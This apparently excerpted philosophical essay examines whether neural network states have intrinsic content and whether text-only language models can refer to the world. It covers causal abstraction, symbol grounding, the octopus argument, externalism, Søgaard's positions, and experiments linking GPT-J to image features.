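The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues know of no pre-trained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable that needs a non-linear map. But they also describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences by storing each symbol as a vector. The vector's size encoded the symbol's position and its direction encoded the symbol's identity, and a linear map can't separate the two. Sutter and colleagues find the linear restriction intuitively appealing, but say they can't formally justify it. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests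 that even a linear map can learn some of the task.

A better-supported reply is to require the map to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. This resembles the problem with large probes, which can memorise a label for every word. But in the other experiments the flexible maps did work on new examples of a familiar kind, so that kind of generalisation isn't enough.

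Geiger and colleagues accept that unrestricted maps show implementation in a thin sense, since they specify how to control the network, but deny that every such implementation explains what the network does. A good explanation should predict behaviour on inputs that were not used to find it. If a child solves the matching task by comparing S1 and S2, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables in language models with linear maps and used them to predict whether the models would handle changed versions of a task, such as one with a price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

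Philosophers could also exclude the strange maps by first deciding which states have content, and then allowing only maps consistent with that content. This would be circular for a causal-role theory, which uses the algorithm to determine content. The reply is available to theories based on function or outside causes, because they determine content independently of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues conclude that causal role alone is not enough to predict how a system will behave or learn in new situations.

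### What "intrinsic" can mean

In the strictest sense, a property is intrinsic if it depends only on the thing that has it. One way to test each theory is to ask whether, under that theory, two networks with identical weights could differ in content.

| Theory | What content depends on | Could identical networks differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | What the state varies with | Yes, if their inputs have different sources |
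| Function and history | What selection or training kept the state for | Yes, if one arose by accident |
| Structural correspondence | Relations that match relations elsewhere | Yes, if links to inputs help to decide between matches |
| Causal role inside the network | The state's causes and effects there | No |
| Causal role extended to the world | Outside causes and effects as well | Yes |

Of the five theories, only the one that bases content on a state's role within the network makes content intrinsic in the strict sense, and that theory doesn't determine whether a state is about takings or temperatures. But people who ask whether a network's meaning is intrinsic often want to know whether it can exist without someone to interpret it. All five theories allow that it can. A woman is an aunt because of her relations to other people, even if nobody has worked out the family tree. Similarly,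 training could have given a hidden unit the function of detecting beds before any researcher looked at it.

People can give something a function without being interpreters of this kind. A thermometer has its function because its makers gave it one, and it keeps that function when nobody is reading it. The makers of VGG-16 chose the photographs, the scene labels and the loss, so its hidden units owe their functions partly to human decisions. But nobody decided that a unit should detect airplanes, and renaming unit 150 would not make it detect boats.

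Harding's own test depends more on people, because the researcher chooses the task. The same state might represent grammatical number when BERT fills in verbs but nothing when BERT predicts whether one passage follows another. Harding deliberately ties representation to a task so that researchers can use her conditions without first settling how a network's states could be about the world outside its inputs.

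## Whether a model trained only on text can refer to the world

An airplane can affect an image classifier without anyone describing it. Light from the airplane enters a camera, which records the pixel values that determine the activation of unit 150 in VGG-16. If someone paints the airplane red before the photograph, the pixel values change. BERT's input, by contrast, changes only if someone notices the paint and writes about it, and BERT then receives code numbers for the tokens in that person's sentence.

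These code numbers are arbitrary. Two photographs of airplanes usually share pixel patterns, but the codes for "airplane" and "aircraft" are no more alike than the codes for "airplane" and "teapot". If we swapped the codes for "airplane" and "teapot" throughout BERT's training text, and swapped their starting vectors too, training would produce the same network with two rows of its vocabulary table swapped. Anything BERT learns about airplanes must come from how people use the word with other words.

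The disjunction problem makes it hard to say whether unit 150 is about airplanes, wings or something else in the photographs. BERT raises a more basic doubt about whether a hidden state can be about airplanes at all, or only about the word "airplane".

### Symbols explained by more symbols

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer could have meanings of their own, rather than meanings supplied by the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols that need defining. He adds in a footnote that all of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. He explains that codebreakers can decipher ancient languages from text alone because they already know another language and a good deal about the world.

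In his proposed solution, a system first learns to detect categories such as horses and stripes from their effects on its sensors, and attaches a name to each. It can then combine the names, so that "zebra" means a horse with stripes. Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from this description, because "horse" and "stripes" are already connected to things in the world.

Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the detectors from sensory inputs paired with names, which fairly describes training an image classifier. But he didn't think producing the name "horse" in front of horses was enough for meaning, since the names must also combine into statements. VGG-16 can't form statements, although its labels are connected to objects. BERT processes whole sentences but has no such connection to objects.

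Harnad's problem concerned symbols that a program manipulates by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks escaped it as long as they didn't aspire to be symbol systems. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the vectors inside language models raise a similar problem. They distinguish five things that researchers mean by "grounding": reference to things in the world, links to perception and action, relations among representations, shared understanding between speakers, and links to a body of knowledge. The first is at issue here. They argue that a model can achieve reference without a body or several kinds of input, and that having these would not guarantee it. Whether BERT is connected to a camera therefore doesn't settle whether it can refer to the world.

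### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) object to claims that BERT and similar models understand language. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between forms and what people use them to communicate. For example, "Open the window!" is a form, and a speaker uses it to ask someone to open an actual window.

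Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts writing the replies itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It can still reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out. Then a bear attacks, and the speaker asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus would have no useful answer. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they asked it a similar question.

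The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning connects linguistic forms with something outside language.
2. A model trained to predict text receives only forms.
3. Forms alone don't contain enough information to learn the connection.

If all three are true, such a model cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives. To conclude that the model's words don't refer to anything, we need a further premise:

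4. Words refer only if whatever produces them has learned the connection.

Bender and Koller accept that extra data could help. They say a model trained only on Java programs would not learn how to run them, but they concede that public Java code includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a certain input. A learner able to interpret those tests would have partial grounding. Bender and Koller also accept that BERT has probably learned something about meaning, in the way that similarity between words reflects part of their meaning.

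The bear example is no longer a good test of what a model can learn from text alone. Current chatbots can give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks, but developers have usually trained them on human feedback, and often on images, as well as text.

### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that words can have meaning without being connected to things outside language. "Justice" has no object anyone could point to, and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one, yet people understand both. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on what stamps look like. A country could issue glass stamps, or stamps that exist only online, and we would still recognise them because people buy them and use them to send letters.

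On this view, the meaning of "postage stamp" consists largely of its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". This is a causal-role theory of content applied to concepts. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what coconuts look like, but may have other parts. Piantadosi and Hill regard reference as one optional part of a concept's role.

They also question the claim that text contains too little information. People's concepts shaped the text, so a model might work back from the text to the relations between those concepts, much as physicists can work back from the moon's movements to gravity. They compare this to AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has never received a zinc ion as input, but it often correctly arranges the parts of a protein around the place where one belongs.

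This reply suits hidden states well, because it says that we have to examine how they relate to each other, whatever the training data and objective were. But the octopus lacks *reference*, and a theory in which meaning doesn't need reference can't show that BERT refers to anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes the related argument that even a theory based on inferences between sentences needs some interaction with the world to ground it.

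### Reference inherited from speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reject the premise that words refer only if whoever produces them has learned what they connect to. They compare ants that happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with a logic student who texts the same sentence after reading the claim in a very short article.

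Luke's claim is false, because Gödel proved the theorem, but it is still about Peano, even though Luke knows nothing else about him and couldn't tell him from Gödel. The ants haven't said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word refers because he, unlike the ants, acquired it from a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano.

Philosophers call this view externalism. Hilary Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid people call "water" looks and behaves like ours but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, by relying on people who know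 the difference.

A language model's training text comes from the same community as Luke's article. If the model belongs to that community in the relevant sense, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though it has never encountered him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a lack of experience, beliefs or abilities concerning Peano is not a good reason to deny that the model belongs, but they don't claim to have shown that it does.

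Inherited reference applies more easily to BERT's output words than to its hidden units, because English speakers have used "Peano" to refer to someone for over a century, while nobody has used a hidden unit such as coordinate 221 to refer to anything. A hidden state could inherit a referent only through a connection with words, and we would need a theory of content to determine which connections are sufficient. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether the model itself refers to Peano or only its words do.

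### Whether reference needs intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept much of externalism but think that speakers also need the right intentions for their words to have meaning. Whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on which the speaker meant. Inheriting a name also requires an intention. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor.

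Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very lightweight, because most speakers couldn't describe it. They see no clear argument that language models can't have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that such intentions can be implicit. For them, an implicit belief requires internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with their properties. An implicit intention is a connection from such a unit to what the speaker says.

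They deny that language models have either, partly because a model stores a single vector for "bat", whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true of the vector at BERT's input, but not of its hidden states, which attention adjusts to fit the surrounding words. Experiments on newer models also seem to find something like the internal units they require. When researchers replaced the "France" state with the "China" state in Claude, its answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to China's.

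Another of their reasons is harder to answer. Transformers can also process proteins, brain scans or browsing histories, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in the vectors indicates that they represent language, let alone countries. The Claude experiment shows that an internal state plays the right role in answers about China, but not that the state is about the country rather than just how people use the word "China" in writing.

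If a language model's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply the meaning by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and that this pretence is often useful. They accept that a photocopy of a book keeps the author's meaning because the copier preserves the text, but language models produce new sentences.

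### Søgaard's map of the positions

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate into five existing positions and adds a sixth. He separates *inferential semantics*, the relations between pieces of text, from *referential semantics*, the relations between text and the world. A model that can infer that buying a car means buying a vehicle has some inferential semantics.

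| Position | Inferential semantics | Reference through internal structure | Reference through outside history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Syntax only | No | No | No |
| 2. Inference only | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Structural | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Historical | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5. Chatbots only | Yes | No | Only with human feedback |
| 6. Søgaard's hybrid | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Søgaard puts Bender and Koller in the syntax-only group, Piantadosi and Hill in the inference-only group, and Mandelkern and Linzen in the historical group. He thinks the syntax-only position is hard to maintain because language models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they must have learned relations that carry over to new sentences.

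He places Coelho Mollo and Millière among those who think chatbots are the only language models that can refer to the world. On this view, people connect a chatbot with the world by correcting its answers, and predicting text does not make that connection. BERT was not trained on such corrections, so it would not refer to the world.

Søgaard objects that the extra training might leave a model's weights unchanged. The original and the "trained" copy would then be identical, but only one of them would refer to anything, and only some of the copies that people later downloaded would refer, which he finds absurd. But externalists already accept a similar result in Twin Earth, where people who are alike on the inside refer to different things. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery also differ only in their history. If identical copies are a problem for the chatbot position, they are also a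 problem for the historical position and for the historical half of Søgaard's own view.

He also argues that the historical position is too permissive, since a model that had learned only to put capital letters after full stops would still have the right connection to its training text. This is a good objection to the claim that such a model understands language, but it has less force against Mandelkern and Linzen, who ask only whether words refer.

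In Søgaard's hybrid, different words can get their reference in different ways. Colour words might depend mainly on internal structure, and proper names mainly on history. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey on the broader question of understanding, in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. It also describes Pavlick's view that studies of models' representations should settle the dispute, not thought experiments alone.

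### Colour words and perceived colours

Abdou and colleagues (2021) tested whether text-only models represent colour words in a way that matches how people perceive colours. They compared distances, checking whether colours that look alike have words with similar vectors.

Suppose people judge red and orange to be 2 units apart, orange and blue 8 apart, and red and blue 9 apart. In the model, the corresponding distances between the words are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The scales differ, but the order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. Three colours are too few to show much, though, because one of the six possible ways to assign the names to the model's vectors would give this order. With ten colours there are over 3.6 million assignments, so a close match is much less likely to be luck.

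Piantadosi and Hill report that a model recovered key parts of the geometry of colour space from text alone. They also cite Patel and Pavlick (2021), who found that models given a few examples connecting words with the things they describe could align the rest of their structure with that of the world. Similarly, three known landmarks that aren't in a straight line are enough to locate everything else on a flat map whose scale or orientation is unknown.

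The colour result is evidence against the premise that forms contain too little information, at least about relations between colours. Text carries this information because people write "reddish orange" far more often than "bluish orange". But the landmarks in the second study came from outside the text, and Bender and Koller already accept that text combined with such data can teach meaning.

### Images inside a text-only model

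Bender and Koller describe another test, in which a model trained on text also receives a large collection of photographs. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller say the model could not answer, because nothing in its training data connects the text to the photographs.

Merullo and colleagues (2022) connected GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights trained only on text, to BEIT, an image model trained without any text. The connection was a single linear map, which they trained on captioned photographs while leaving the weights of both models unchanged. BEIT turns a photograph into 196 vectors, one for each patch. The map multiplies each vector by the same matrix to produce 4,096 numbers, and GPT-J receives the results as if they were tokens. GPT-J's captions were about as good as those it wrote with image features from CLIP, which had learned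 from images and text together.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) compares this problem with William Molyneux's 1688 question to John Locke about whether a person born blind, on gaining sight, would recognise by eye objects known only by touch. In 2011, researchers found that newly sighted people could not do so at once but learned within days. GPT-J also needed some training to connect text and images, but the connection could be simple.

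#### Neurons that turn image features into words

Schwettmann and colleagues looked for the place where image features become words. For each photograph, they took the first noun in GPT-J's caption and estimated how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to it:

contribution = z × (change in the noun's score for a small change in z)

Here z is the neuron's value before the nonlinearity. If z is 2 and the noun's score rises by 0.3 for each unit increase in z, the contribution is 0.6. The researchers kept the 100 neurons with the highest contributions and used the output matrix to find the ten words that each neuron promoted most. They then analysed the neurons for which at least seven of the ten were English words of three letters or more, which was about half of them. One neuron in layer 14 was active on horses and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

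They scored these words on 1,000 photographs using CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a text fits an image, and BERTScore, which measures the text's similarity to people's descriptions of the image.

| Text compared with the photograph | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Words nearest to random vectors | 19.22 | 0.329 |
| Words nearest to the mapped image vectors | 19.17 | 0.329 |
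| Neurons' words, paired with photographs at random | 21.74 | 0.363 |
| Neurons' words, paired with the right photograph | 23.43 | 0.385 |
| GPT-J's captions | 23.62 | 0.525 |

The mapped vectors did no better than random ones, so the map doesn't simply turn a picture of a horse into the input vector for "horse". Words that fit the picture appear only deeper in GPT-J. The neurons' scores are the best for each photograph, so we should compare them with the scores for the same neurons' words when paired with photographs at random. The difference is 1.69 points on CLIPScore.

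The neurons also affected the captions. When the researchers removed 6,400 of the neurons with the highest contributions, about 1.4% of GPT-J's feed-forward neurons, the probability of the noun fell by 80% on average. Removing as many random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Some of this drop is expected, because the researchers had chosen the neurons for their contribution to that noun. The photographs provide more independent evidence. Across 12 object categories, the neurons' active regions matched the object's outline better than those of random neurons from the same layers.

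GPT-J may not have had a neuron for horses before it received any images. The map was trained to produce the right captions, so it could have learned to send horse features to whichever neurons already promoted the word "horse". Training the same kind of map for a text model with random weights would be a useful control. The experiments do show that GPT-J's text-trained states are organised well enough for one matrix to make them respond usefully to pictures.

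### Whether vision and language models converge

If vision and language models arranged their states in sufficiently similar ways, we could match the two arrangements without captions, as we might match two unlabelled maps of the same coastline. Matching them this way would meet the conditions of Bender and Koller's photograph test and be much stronger evidence against the premise that forms contain too little information.

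Søgaard thinks the evidence supports this. He cites work that found similar arrangements in models of different languages (2020), in vision and language models (2023), and in language models with different architectures (2025). Researchers have used such similarities to build bilingual dictionaries without any translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that if translation learned without such examples became as accurate as translation learned from paired sentences, it would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Bilingual dictionaries are less relevant to reference than matches between words and images, because matching "dog" with "Hund" connects two words without connecting either to dogs.

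Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance matches and showed that the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis depends on the level of agreement expected by chance. Suppose we give 1,000 photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then compare each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. If the models arranged the items in unrelated ways, the two lists would share an average of about 0.1 neighbours per item, or 1% of the ten. For other measures, the chance level can depend on the models themselves.

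Some agreement on local structure remained after the correction. A vision model and a language model may both put dogs near wolves and chairs near tables, even if the distance between dogs and chairs differs in the two models. That is some evidence that text preserves relations found in images, but it is less useful for matching the two from scratch. People also choose what to photograph and what to write about, so the agreement could come partly from the same human interests shaping both kinds of data.

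### One structure, many domains

Even a perfect match would not settle what the vectors refer to, because a structure can fit more than one set of things, a problem the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. If the vectors for "red", "orange" and "blue" lie along a line, with "orange" 1 unit from "red" and 3 from "blue", they might match three colours. They would match three towns on a straight road equally well if the middle town were 1 kilometre from one neighbour and 3 from the other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the same point about the word "and". A device that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 has the structure of "and", but its ones and zeros could stand for true and false, or for high and low voltage.

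Søgaard replies that matches with language models aren't trivial, because the way of measuring distance between vectors is fixed and the relations have to be ones that people recognise. A match is also less trivial when the structure is large. It is easy to find three towns spaced like three words, but it would be very hard to find a road map that matched the irregular distances among thousands of words. He also argues that models use these distances to make inferences, and that models whose structure matches other languages or databases more closely do better on tasks. This is some evidence that the match helps to explain their success, though something else about better models might improve both the match and their performance.

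He claims evidence only for *weak* referential semantics, by which he means a match with some representation of the world, such as an image model's vectors. He reserves the term *strong* referential semantics for a connection with the world itself.

Once we know that the words are about colours, a rich enough structure could determine which word goes with which colour, but it can't make the words about colours. The vectors that match perceived colours may also match the wavelengths that paints reflect, or people's habits of comparing colours in writing, because these are all related. Structure alone doesn't determine which of them the vectors represent.

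Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English*, that has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings, and whose speakers happen to produce text with exactly the same statistics. A BERT trained on English* text could end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so its hidden states and the distances between them would also be the same. If "coconut" refers to one thing in the English model's output and something else in the English* model's, only the history of the two communities can explain the difference.
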